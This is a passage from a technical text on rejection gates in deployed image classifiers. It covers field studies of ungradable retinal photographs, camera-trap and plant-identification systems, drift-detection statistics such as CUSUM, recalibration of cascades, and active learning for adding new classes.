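Reviewers make mistakes too. When Yang and colleagues assembled their new-class images, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could reliably distinguish from the known ones. Violins and violas, for instance, look almost identical unless they are side by side. They spent another 6 hours removing images with possible labelling errors. An operator can't discard difficult uploads, so the form needs a "cannot tell" option, and a second person should check some of the pictures independently. The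 form should also have separate questions about appearance and content, because a picture can be both blurred and of an unlisted breed. A sharper photograph of such a dog might help an expert identify the breed, but the user would still not get an answer from the classifier.

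## Observation of deployed systems: what arrives and what rejection does to users

Developers can measure a gate's error rates on pictures they have collected, but they need a deployed system to learn what people send and how they react to a refusal. Researchers have observed such systems in eye clinics, wildlife camera networks and a plant identification app.

### Eye clinics in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which may cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs and usually emailed the normal-looking ones to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The results typically came back one to two weeks later, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020).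 The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients.

Google Health installed a deep-learning system in 11 clinics to shorten the wait for results. The system could give a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory (MIT Technology Review, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, 2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, and a gate rejected any photograph below a quality threshold as "ungradable". Beede and colleagues visited the clinics over eight months to observe and interview the nurses, while a separate trial measured the system's accuracy.

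The gate rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and blur or dark areas can hide the parts of the eye that the system needs to assess. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the study's lead researcher adds that clinicians differ over which images they can grade, depending on their equipment and experience. A nurse's judgment of an image could therefore differ from the gate's result without either being clearly wrong.

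At first, when the system rejected a photograph, the nurse told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing it. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the travel and cost. Rejections thus affected who took part, so the rejection rate among participants may differ from the rate among everyone who came to be screened.

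Slow internet caused further delays, because the system analysed the images on a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she and her colleagues had screened only 10 in the first two hours. Testing the model on stored images would not have revealed these delays.

The researchers then changed the procedure for rejected images so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's medical records and referred the patient only if that seemed necessary. The review spared patients some unnecessary trips but took up specialists' time.

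*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the problems to the high-quality training images and a poor understanding of how the clinics worked. Both explanations are plausible, but no clinic in the field study tried a looser threshold or better lighting for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how many rejections came from the light, the hurry or the threshold. The accuracy trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, doesn't settle this either, because its referral figure (2,412 of 7,651 patients, or 31.5%) combines retinal disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight.

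### Ungradable photographs in later deployments

Other clinics have since reported similar rejection rates, and a few have checked them against human judgement. After the Aravind Eye Hospital in India deployed Google's algorithm, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a sample of about 1% of the photographs, and human graders assessed them. The table compares their result with two others:

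| Setting | Ungradable according to the software | Ungradable according to people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aravind, 4,537 patients at 45 sites | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| A study cited in a scoping review | 36% | 16% |
| A public clinic in Moga, India, 686 eyes | 0.6% | 7.3% |

At Aravind, the algorithm rejected 947 photographs and the graders rejected 596. The graders could therefore read at least 351 of the photographs the algorithm rejected, so at least 37% of its rejections were unnecessary by their standard. The share is higher if the graders rejected any photographs that the algorithm accepted.

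Brant and colleagues found sight-threatening disease in 10.1% of the photographs that people could grade. If the rate was the same among the 947 rejected patients, referring them all would send about 96 people with such disease to a specialist, along with about 850 without it. But the rate may differ, and some of the 850 would have another reason to go. The scoping review in the table, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists six studies in which cataracts or other clouding of the eye spoiled the images. A cataract can make a photograph useless for detecting retinopathy, but it may also be a good reason to see an eye doctor.

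The software in Moga made the opposite mistake and accepted eyes it should have rejected. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The software rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract. It also found retinopathy in 18.2% of the cases it graded, while the human graders found it in 28.9% of theirs. An operator who looked only at the software's log would see few rejections and conclude that almost nobody was inconvenienced. These errors were discovered only because people had graded the same eyes.

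Staff and equipment probably account for part of the variation between clinics. MDedge reported a comparison of American clinics in which 42.5% of primary care photographs were ungradable, against 14.5% of those from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the primary care photographs, while the specialty clinics used trained photographers. Training is an obvious explanation, but the two groups of clinics may also have had different patients.

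Some systems reject patients who don't have the required number of images. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, missing images prevented the IDx-DR system from analysing 7.8% of patients and its competitor RetCAD from analysing 5.7%. IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, so including patients with only one eye would require changing its specification rather than using a better camera. RetCAD accepts between one and eight images per eye and can analyse a single eye.

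The simplest remedy for a bad photograph is to take another before the patient leaves. In a programme at the Mayo Clinic, staff responded to an ungradable result by dilating the patient's pupils with eye drops and repeating the photograph, as *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes. Seminara, in *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, reports excellent gradability and no false negatives among the programme's 1,052 patients. (How reassuring the absence of false negatives is depends on how many of the 1,052 had the disease.)

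*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with built-in handling of rejected images, which the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has used routinely since July 2020. One network selects the most standard views, usually the sharpest, from however many pictures the nurse took. A second classifies the central view as gradable if at least 80% of the back of the eye is visible. A third checks for disease whether or not the image passes, so a single haemorrhage in a bad photograph can still lead to a referral. The system also recommends referral for ungradable images, but a general practitioner decides whether to refer. If the practitioner agrees, an ophthalmologist first reads the images remotely and calls the patient in only if an examination seems necessary.

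Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the tool arrived with 22,962 screened afterwards. With the tool, three of the four practitioners referred more of the patients who needed it. Practitioners agreed with at least 94.6% of the tool's recommendations not to refer, but with between 23.4% and 86.6% of its recommendations to refer, depending on the practitioner. An ophthalmologist reviewed a sample of the referrals that practitioners had turned down and judged 93% of them justified. However, the study had no parallel group without the tool, and the tool arrived during the first year of the pandemic, which may have changed who came for screening.

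Published accuracy figures often exclude rejected images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, lists the lack of data on ungradable images as a major limitation of the studies it covers and cites another review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded such images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, still reports accuracy among gradable cases.

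Sensitivity calculated only on accepted photographs can leave out many patients. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the gate rejects 20 of their photographs, and the system detects disease in 95% of the others. It finds 76 patients and misses 4. The published sensitivity is 95% whatever happens to the 20 rejected patients. If all of them see a specialist who recognises the disease, the programme finds 96 of the 100. If half of them stay at home instead, it finds 86.

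### Wildlife cameras

Camera traps take a picture when something moves in front of them, and often it is only grass. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports that 27 cameras at the Welgevonden reserve in South Africa sent 37,900 images between May 2022 and February 2023. Conservation AI, a platform that Fergus's research group has since retired, detected something in 18,520 of them, about 49%. The rest would have included empty frames and any animals the model missed, but the totals don't show how many of each.

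Models that do well on familiar cameras often fail on new ones. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) pointed out that earlier studies, including one with 94.9% accuracy, had not reported results for locations missing from the training data. In *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence* (2021), a model trained in the French Jura recognised only 8% of the chamois (a goat-like mountain animal) at a site in Ain and often labelled the rest as other species.

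*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) splits the identification of animals in camera trap images into two steps. A general detector finds animals anywhere in the world, and a smaller classifier, trained on local pictures, identifies their species. The detector, now called MegaDetector, also looks for people and vehicles, and users can skip the frames in which it finds nothing.

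SpeciesNet applies the same design worldwide. It passes what MegaDetector finds to a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, trained on over 65 million images. To limit the damage from doubtful answers, SpeciesNet filters its predictions by the camera's country. If it is still uncertain, it gives a genus, a family or just "animal", similar to "dog, breed unknown" in the dog app.

Fergus tested SpeciesNet on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. It found an animal in 97.7% of them, but its answers varied in how useful they were:

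| SpeciesNet's answer | Approximate share of images |
|---|---:|
| Correct species | 53% |
| Wrong species | 4% |
| Correct but broader category | 32% |
| Wrong broader category | 8% |
| Blank, unclassified or a person | 4% |

Fergus gives SpeciesNet's accuracy as 53.0% because he counts every broader category as an error. He is concerned with alerts, and a ranger who has asked to hear about buffalo gets no message if the software reports "bovidae family". The same label helps someone sorting a year's worth of pictures, since it leaves far fewer to go through. If such labels count as correct, SpeciesNet was right about 85% of the time. Even with the country filter, it gave some odd answers, such as "cervidae family" (deer) for African antelopes.

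A regional system with the same two-stage design, DeepFaune-SSA, identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images. The comparison favours it, because Fergus selected only images of animals that match its 33 classes or are close relatives of them, while SpeciesNet chose among more than 2,000 labels. He excluded relatives such as the vervet monkey from the 90.1%, and in a separate score by genus he counted the name of the listed relative as correct. The test included no animals unlike all 33 classes and no empty frames, so it doesn't show how DeepFaune-SSA would handle such animals or how many empty frames the detectors would have passed.

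In the test, MegaDetector's two versions missed about 2% of the animals. Two detectors that Fergus's own group had released, which find and name the animal in a single step, missed about a quarter. One of them found nothing in 847 images of spotted hyenas.

Missed animals are hard to discover in service because nobody has a reason to open a frame that the software has marked as empty. Fergus describes a miss that he caught on the test bench in his own alert system, Trap Tracker RT. A simulated camera took 40 seconds to upload a picture of a zebra over a weak connection. The software read the file after one second, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert. It now waits until the file has stopped growing and, for JPEG images, until the end-of-image marker has arrived. A better classifier would not have solved the problem, because the image itself was good.

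*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) introduces a model for British mammals. It reports how confident the model was on test images and how many it flagged for review, but does not check the model's answers against human labels. A low flagging rate is useful only if the unflagged answers are right. The paper warns that accuracy routinely drops when such models are used at a new site.

Images without animals can also be valuable. In a survey that Fergus cites, over 90% of the researchers said their cameras had photographed people, usually by accident. A species classifier has no class for people, but an anti-poaching patrol may be looking for them. Trap Tracker RT therefore keeps the detector's "person" and "vehicle" labels, which can trigger their own alerts. Operators also have to decide who may see pictures of people, since laws in several countries restrict sending images of identifiable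 people abroad.

### Plant identification

Users of Pl@ntNet, an app that identifies plants from photographs, submitted more than 2.3 million queries in 2015, but fewer than 3% became shared observations that other people had confirmed. In an earlier paper, Dufour-Kowalski, Müller and Bonnet called the validated data the "tip of the iceberg". People are presumably more willing to share a good picture of a wild flower than a failed one of a houseplant, so the shared observations make the app's inputs look better than they are.

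Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2025), in *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)*, describe a public competition that used the raw queries instead. The organisers supplied 113,205 training pictures of 1,000 western European species. The 8,000 test pictures came from the app, and 3,367 of them (42%) showed something other than those species. Botanists labelled 1,821 of these by hand and had to create 144 new tags, including hands and legs, artificial plants, mushrooms, food and "Unidentified Vegetal Object". The other 1,546 showed plants from outside western Europe.

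The 42% results from how the organisers assembled the set. They used only queries from logged-in users, removed pictures of people for privacy, and included the foreign plants and as many outsiders as the botanists had time to label. As with MonuMAI's hand-picked test set, the share in the real stream is unknown, and Goëau and colleagues say it could be much higher.

Eight research groups submitted 29 sets of results, which the organisers scored by mean average precision. For each species, they ranked the pictures a system had given that name, from most to least confident. At each correct picture, they calculated the share of pictures so far that were correct, then averaged those shares. The final score is the mean of these averages over all species. Suppose the test includes two pictures of a certain orchid, and the system gives that orchid's name to both and to a picture of a plastic one.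 If the plastic orchid ranks last, the shares are 1/1 and 2/2, and the average is 1. If it ranks first, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and the average is 0.58.

The best system scored 0.827 on the known species alone and 0.742 when the test included other images. Rejection methods hardly helped. One group trained an extra network to tell plants from other objects, which raised its score from 0.736 to 0.738. The gain was larger, from 0.683 to 0.704, on 26 potentially invasive species that the organisers scored separately. Another group added a confidence threshold, and its score fell from 0.629 to 0.367. Its score on the known species alone also fell, from 0.696 to 0.378, so the threshold had mostly removed plants it should have kept.

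Goëau and colleagues conclude that none of the rejection methods improved robustness, but the scoring partly explains this. If a system gives one name per picture, a confidence threshold only removes the lowest-confidence entries from each list, which can lower the average precision or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it. A system that submits several names per picture can gain a little. A user of the app would still benefit if the threshold withheld a doubtful name for a plastic orchid.

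The organisers also made the test harder by removing known plants. When only a quarter of the pictures showed a known species, no system scored above 0.45. One group had submitted the same system with several thresholds. The lowest did best on the official test, but a higher one did better when most pictures were outsiders. Narasimhan and colleagues derived this dependence on the OOD share in theory, and these results show it with pictures from real users. All these systems date from 2016, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but developers could still run a new gate on the labelled test pictures, which ImageCLEF's *PlantCLEF 2016* (2016) offers for download along with the scoring program.

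### Who bears the cost of a wrong rejection

Rejection does little harm to the plant app's users. Someone whose photograph the app refuses is probably still standing next to the plant and can take another or give up. They also know about the refusal and can judge whether it was silly.

In the Thai clinics, patients also knew about the refusal but could do little about it. Under the first rule, they bore the whole burden in travel and lost pay, and nurses had to deliver the news. Remote review at Navarre, and later in Thailand, moved most of the burden to specialists, who can handle it only while rejects are fairly rare. At Aravind's rate, 1,000 patients would produce about 209 photographs for review, which is much less work than reading all 1,000 but still substantial in a country with few specialists.

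With wildlife cameras, the people affected by a rejection may never learn that it happened. Project PARC in Kenya has used three cameras since September 2026 to reduce conflict between people and elephants. When the software detects an elephant, its alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared by the local community. If it misses the elephant, the valve stays shut and no message goes out. The project uses one of the single-step detectors that missed about a quarter of the animals in Fergus's test, although that is an overall figure, not the rate for elephants. Fergus suggests switching to the two-stage system.

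Because the people at the well can't retake the photograph and didn't choose the threshold, operators of such a system have more reason to accept false alarms than the makers of a plant app do. They also need to check a random sample of the frames marked as empty, since no user will report the ones marked wrongly.

Location filters can also harm people beyond the system's users. One purpose of the LifeCLEF task was to detect invasive plants early from the pictures that app users send. A filter that allows only species already recorded in a country would remove many implausible answers, but it would also reject the first correct identification of a new arrival. The user would not learn the plant's name, and the country might lose its best chance to remove the plant before it spread.

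## Studies of upkeep: drift, recalibration and adding new classes

Phones, users and popular dog breeds change, so a classifier open to the public needs upkeep. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues expect a cascade to make this easier. Each gate represents a concept that people understand, so a rejection should show developers which part needs repair. They should be able to tune each gate separately "without destabilizing the system". The monuments that the style gate rejects should also give experts a high-quality pool in which to look for new styles. The team ran no experiments on upkeep, but other studies are relevant to each of these expectations.

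### From a rejection to a repair

If a cascade wrongly rejects a picture, the log shows which gate rejected it, and developers can retrain that gate or move its threshold. A single detector's score doesn't locate the error in this way. But the log can't show whether later gates would also have rejected the picture, because they never received it.

In the earlier example of blurred photographs, each of four gates passed 60% of them, and the cascade passed 13%. Suppose the developers trace many of these rejections to the animal gate and repair it perfectly. The cascade will still pass only 22% (0.6³), because the other three gates still reject blurred photographs. The developers can find this out before the repair by running the wrongly rejected photographs through the other gates. The results are meaningful because the photographs show dogs, which those gates learned to recognise.

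A gate that works as designed still rejects some pictures it should accept, so one wrong rejection doesn't prove that anything has broken. Developers need to know when the rejection rate changes, usually without labels for the incoming pictures.

### Detecting change without labels

In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested several alarm rules on simulated streams of 4,000 pictures. They used a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and took outsiders from 166 other classes. Outsiders made up 1% of the first 2,000 pictures in each stream and a larger share of the rest, from 2% in the mildest version to 25% in the most severe. The software had to locate this change by examining batches of 100 pictures. The team ran 10,000 streams for each of 24 versions.

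The simplest rule averages the top softmax percentages in a batch and raises an alarm if the average is too low. A better one compares the whole spread of scores. It fits a bell curve to the batch, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and compares it with a reference curve whose mean is *m* and standard deviation *s*:

*D* = ln(*s* / σ) + [σ² + (μ − *m*)²] / (2*s*²) − ½

*D* is zero when the curves are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the scores normally average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.20. In a new batch, a few outsiders score very low and the other pictures slightly higher than usual, so the average is still 0.80 but the standard deviation is 0.26. The averaging rule gives no alarm, while *D* rises to about 0.08, which may exceed its threshold. (Scores cannot exceed 1, so the team fitted curves cut off at that limit.)

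They also tried scores from an "extreme value machine", which uses a picture's distance from a known class's training examples to estimate how likely the picture is to belong to that class. One rule using these scores counts only pictures that are probably outsiders and compares the total with the total that the expected OOD share would produce. The rule therefore responds to an increase in outsiders, whereas *D* can also rise when outsiders become rarer.

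All the rules that used the spread of scores or the probable outsiders did much better than the average. With batches of only 20 or 25 pictures, the softmax version of *D* became less reliable than the versions that used the extreme value machine. With thresholds strict enough to avoid all false alarms, even the best rule missed the change in 5.68% of streams. Some alarms came late even when a quarter of the pictures were outsiders, because many outsiders get scores similar to those of known classes.

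Small changes in the share of outsiders would be hard to detect even with a perfect gate. If 1% of pictures are outsiders, about 37% of batches of 100 contain none, and at 2% about 13% contain none, so one batch isn't enough to tell the two rates apart reliably. Larger batches help, but they delay the alarm.

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, took their alarm rules from a method used in factories to separate ordinary variation in a process from changes that have a particular cause. The team, most of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a clinic that handles 100 radiological images a day for 60 days. They calculated a daily average of how closely the images' features resembled those of the training data.

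The three-sigma rule raises an alarm when the day's value is more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. The other rule, CUSUM, adds up deviations over time. For an increase, it calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ₀ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is today's value, μ₀ is the normal mean and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*, and a mirror-image sum covers decreases. Common settings are half a standard deviation for *k* and four for *h*.

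Suppose the dog app receives 1,000 pictures a day and normally rejects 18.5% of them. Chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If the underlying rate rises to 20.5%, the CUSUM total grows by about 1.4 points a day and passes its limit of 4.9 on the fourth day. A three-sigma alarm goes off only when the daily rate passes about 22.2%, which would take about eleven days on average at the new rate.

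In the simulations, the number of outsiders increased on day 31:

| Incoming images | Outsiders | Share of outsiders | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM delay | CUSUM false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | Vertical slices | 0–1%, then 3–5% | One alarm, on day 37 | 2–4 days | None |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 0–1%, then 2–4% | No alarm | 1–2 days | None |

Larger values of the allowance *k* generally gave later alarms. Zamzmi and colleagues also mixed children's chest X-rays into the adult ones. CUSUM quickly detected the increase in children's X-rays but gave several false alarms beforehand. The researchers attribute these to older children whose X-rays resemble those of adults.

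The CT result is encouraging because monitoring worked even though the detector was rather poor at judging single images. The detector wrongly flagged about 15% of the horizontal slices, yet the daily average still revealed an increase of a few percentage points in the share of out-of-domain images. A monitor can tolerate constant errors because it only has to detect change.

The comparison may be unfair to the three-sigma rule. The paper describes limits based on the variation among individual images, but the average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much. If the team used the same limits for daily averages, they were about ten times too wide. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence. According to standard tables, CUSUM with the common settings gives a false alarm about every 168 days, so about five months in six would pass without one. In a real clinic, weekends and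 seasons would also change the mix of images, which could cause more false alarms.

False alarms add up when operators run many tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, one test a day gives at least one false alarm in 79% of 30-day months. Daily tests on four gates would produce about six false alarms a month. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that several detectors raised alarms on multiple days although the data had not changed. The worst was the population stability index, which compares how much of the data falls into each range of values. With fewer than 200 samples a day, it raised an alarm on nearly all 30 days. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms for three other detectors but made them less sensitive to real changes.

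An alarm can also correctly detect a change that doesn't matter. A new phone, for example, may make every picture slightly warmer in colour without changing any of the classifier's answers. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor designed to detect changes that damage performance, using disagreement between predictive models as the warning sign. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset, and report few false alarms under harmless changes. This brings monitoring closer to the model scope discussed earlier. However, models that make the same mistake will not disagree about it.

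Classifiers that update themselves can hide drift from a monitor that tracks their error. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studied collections of decision trees that learn continuously from a stream while an external monitor watches for rising error. The trees can adapt before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Replacing trees at the start of a change removed only 0.71% of the excess error but lowered the monitor's detection rate by 31 percentage points. With false alarms under control, the monitor couldn't detect increases in error below 12 percentage points. These experiments didn't use images, but they are a reason to log every automatic update to a gate, because without a log, a stable error rate could conceal a large change in the inputs.

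### What a rising rejection rate can mean

Take again the gate from the introduction, which rejects 185 of every 1,000 pictures. A month later it rejects 270, and CUSUM has raised an alarm. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | Outsiders rejected | Known breeds rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the increase | 95 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 185 |
| New users send more outsiders | 190 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 270 |
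| A popular phone's camera blurs pictures | 95 of 100 | 175 of 900 | 270 |
| The threshold has drifted and is too strict | 98 of 100 | 172 of 900 | 270 |

If the rejections come from new users submitting images outside the domain, the gate is working properly, and the app may need a clearer description. If they come from a phone with a blurry camera, the developers should advise its owners or train the classifier on blurry pictures. If the threshold has drifted, the developers should reset it. An operator who sees only the total number of rejections might loosen the threshold in every case and let in many of the new users' out-of-domain images.

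Developers can narrow down the cause by having people label 100 random rejects. About 70 should be outsiders if more outsiders are arriving, and about 35 if the camera or the threshold has changed. To tell those two apart, the developers can run the gate on stored pictures from before the increase. If it still rejects 10% of the known breeds, the incoming pictures have changed, but if it rejects 19%, the gate has changed.

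A steady rejection rate can hide problems too. If the share of outsiders falls to 5% while the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, the gate still rejects 18.5% of all pictures. Operators therefore need to label a small random sample regularly, even when there is no alarm.

Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to judge its effects and how to correct the cause. For the shelter's fixed camera, the immediate response might be to send all pictures to staff. The developers could then compare new pictures with stored ones and, depending on what they find, clean the lens or retrain the gate.

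### Tuning one gate at a time

One advantage of tuning a single gate while the others stay fixed is that loosening it can't make the cascade reject a picture it used to accept. Likewise, tightening it can't lead to new acceptances. Developers can therefore limit their review to pictures whose result at the altered gate has changed.

However, the other thresholds may no longer be good choices. Suppose the animal gate rejects too many blurred dogs, so the developers loosen it. Each week, it now passes 60 more pictures of known breeds, nearly all blurred, and 160 more pictures of cars, toys and other objects. Before the change, 900 known-breed pictures reached the breed gate each week, and 855 (95%) passed. If the breed gate passes half of the 60 additional pictures, it now passes 885 of 960. Its recall on known breeds has fallen to 92%, even though the developers haven't changed its threshold.

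If we also assume that 10% of the additional objects pass the remaining gates, the app names a breed for 16 more cars and toys a week. The earlier scoring gives 10 penalty points for a wrong answer and 2 for refusing a known breed. Even if the app names all 30 newly accepted dogs correctly, the change removes 60 penalty points and adds 160.

The developers could loosen the breed gate to restore its 95% recall, but that would also admit more unlisted breeds. A better method is to choose the gates' thresholds together, by trying different combinations on a labelled sample of the whole stream and comparing the final errors.

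Recalibration can also make a threshold drift. MonuMAI's style gate uses the 95th percentile of entropy scores from monuments in known styles. Suppose an operator recalculates such a threshold every month, using only the pictures the gate accepted. The original threshold passes 95% of known-class pictures, the next passes 95% of those, and so on. After six recalculations, the gate passes only about 70% (0.95⁷) of the known-class pictures that arrive, even if the stream hasn't changed. The operator can prevent this by calibrating on labelled pictures drawn from both accepted and rejected inputs.

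A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a cascade, it needs several groups of stored pictures, with labels from people:

| Stored pictures | What the developers check after a change |
|---|---|
| A random sample of answered pictures | Which pictures now get a different answer, or none |
| Correct rejections from each gate | Which pictures now pass the whole cascade |
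| Wrong rejections from each gate | How many now get the right answer |
| Borderline cases from the specification | Whether the results match the experts' rulings |

The developers compare the old and new versions on the same pictures, first at the altered gate and then across the whole cascade. They need to include previously accepted pictures because the harm from a tighter gate is that it rejects some of these, which a test on past rejects alone can't show. If none of 300 randomly chosen pictures that the system previously answered gets a worse result, the developers can be 95% confident that the change harms fewer than about 1% of such pictures.

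Teams shouldn't use the test pictures for training or for choosing thresholds, because that would inflate the new version's test results. It also helps to keep part of the collection fixed, so that results are comparable over several years, and to refresh the rest with recent uploads, so that the test covers pictures from the latest phones.

### Finding new classes in a mixed stream

Somebody must label rejected pictures before they can be used to add a new class. Active learning can limit that work, but many of the most unfamiliar pictures in an open stream are irrelevant, such as screenshots or photos of car parks. A system that selects pictures for labelling only because they look unfamiliar may therefore waste an expert's time.

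In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning*, Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2025) designed Joda, a method that selects images to label from a pool containing known classes, relevant new classes and irrelevant images. In each round, they train the classifier on all the labelled images. They use outlier exposure for images that people have marked as irrelevant, with a weight of 0.5, the same as in MonuMAI's style gate. They don't train the network to be uncertain about relevant new classes, so the features of those classes can stay closer to those of the known classes.

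Joda then filters the unlabelled pictures by energy:

*E* = −ln(*e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂ + … + *e*^*s*ₙ)

The values *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the network's scores for the known classes before softmax. For the three breeds in the introduction, with scores of 6, 3 and 1, the energy is about −6.1. If every score is ten lower, softmax still gives the top breed 95%, but the energy rises to about 3.9. Energy therefore reflects the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. Joda sets the energy threshold that gives the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate on the labelled pictures, and removes everything above it.

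From the remaining images, it selects those that are ambiguous between classes, favouring classes with few labels. People label these images, and the next round begins. The first round has no filter unless some irrelevant images already have labels.

Schmidt and colleagues tested Joda on three datasets, usually with 60% of the classes known at the start. People labelled 1,000 images per round for CIFAR-10 and 2,500 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A new class joined the known classes after 100 labels in CIFAR-10, 50 in CIFAR-100 and 25 in TinyImageNet. The irrelevant images were random noise, handwritten digits, scenes or blurred images of other ImageNet classes.

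Joda selected almost no irrelevant pictures in eight of ten combinations of collections and irrelevant images. It also discovered new classes faster than every competing method. In the other two, the only method that filtered better failed to find all the new classes. Removing the filter or the outlier exposure made the results clearly worse.

The filtering measure also counts a picture of a known class as a success, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that most labels went to new classes. The labelling budget is also large for a small app. At 20 seconds each, 2,500 labels take about 14 hours, and distinguishing rare breeds will probably take longer. The irrelevant images in the tests came from sources that look different from the main collection, whereas wolves and toy dogs might be harder to filter out without also losing new breeds.

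A developer who labels only the pictures with the highest OOD scores may keep finding the same new classes and miss others. In *Deep Active Learning in the Open World*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on three classes from CIFAR-100 and found that most of the unlabelled pictures with the highest scores came from a few of the unknown classes.

Their method, ALOE, therefore groups the pictures before scoring them. If people can label 100 pictures in a round and 60 classes are known, ALOE sorts the unlabelled pictures into 200 groups by their features. It counts a picture as a probable outsider if it fails a threshold that 95% of the labelled pictures pass. It then selects the picture with the highest OOD score from each of the 100 groups with the largest shares of probable outsiders. Grouping first worked better than filtering by score first.

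Xie and colleagues used image collections in which some classes have many pictures and others very few, which is probably closer to what a public app receives. On one such version of ImageNet, ALOE needed 70% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. It did best in all six settings they compared.

They also found a trade-off between discovering new classes and improving known ones. Their accuracy measure gives every class equal weight and scores undiscovered classes as zero, which strongly rewards discovery. If nine-tenths of the dog app's users own one of ten common breeds, those users might benefit more from better labels for their breeds than from a new class for a breed the app sees twice a year.

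### What a pool of rejects leaves out

Both methods choose from an unlabelled pool that includes pictures similar to the classifier's training data, whereas the pool Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues propose contains only pictures the style gate rejects.

Their published error rates allow an estimate of the pool's contents. Based on the test set's stated counts, about 980 known-style monuments and 720 unfamiliar ones pass the monument gate. The style gate's results imply that it rejects about 19% of the known styles and 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The pool would hold about 180 known-style monuments and 680 unfamiliar ones, plus some ordinary buildings. That is a useful concentration of new styles, but if users sent five known-style monuments for every unfamiliar one, nearly half of the pool would show styles the app already covers.

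The more serious problem is what never reaches the pool. Suppose Estonian hounds and Samoyeds are both missing from the dog app's list. Estonian hounds look like beagles, so the breed gate usually accepts them and the app calls them beagles. Samoyeds look less like the listed breeds:

| Unlisted breed | Pictures received | Rejected, so in the pool | Accepted and misnamed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Samoyed | 500 | 450 | 50 |
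| Estonian hound | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The gate's errors determine which pictures enter the pool, so the pool underrepresents the classes the gate handles worst. A developer who looks only at the pool will add the Samoyed before the Estonian hound, although the hound is twice as common and causes fourteen times as many wrong answers.

The same bias affects training. The 300 rejected hounds are probably the ones that look least like beagles. A classifier that learns the new class from them may keep misclassifying the other hounds as beagles. If the developers also take their test pictures from the pool, the results will look good because the test will contain none of the difficult hounds.

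Labelling a random sample of accepted pictures reduces the bias. Suppose people label 10% of rejected pictures and 1% of accepted ones. Each labelled reject then represents 10 pictures, and each labelled accepted picture represents 100. For the Estonian hound, they would expect to find about 30 rejects and 7 accepted pictures, for an estimated total of 30 × 10 + 7 × 100 = 1,000. Seven pictures give only a rough estimate, but they show that the classifier is accepting some hounds. The developers can then look for more among the accepted pictures it classified as beagles. Earlier gates also reject some relevant pictures, so the sample should include pictures rejected there.

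### When a class becomes known

Adding the Estonian hound to the list affects much more than the number of breeds:

- **Training data.** The developers label hound pictures and add them to the known classes. They must also remove hounds from the outlier-exposure set, or they will train the network both to recognise the breed and to be uncertain about it. If MonuMAI added Mudéjar, it would have to move any Mudéjar monuments out of its Wikimedia examples of unfamiliar styles.
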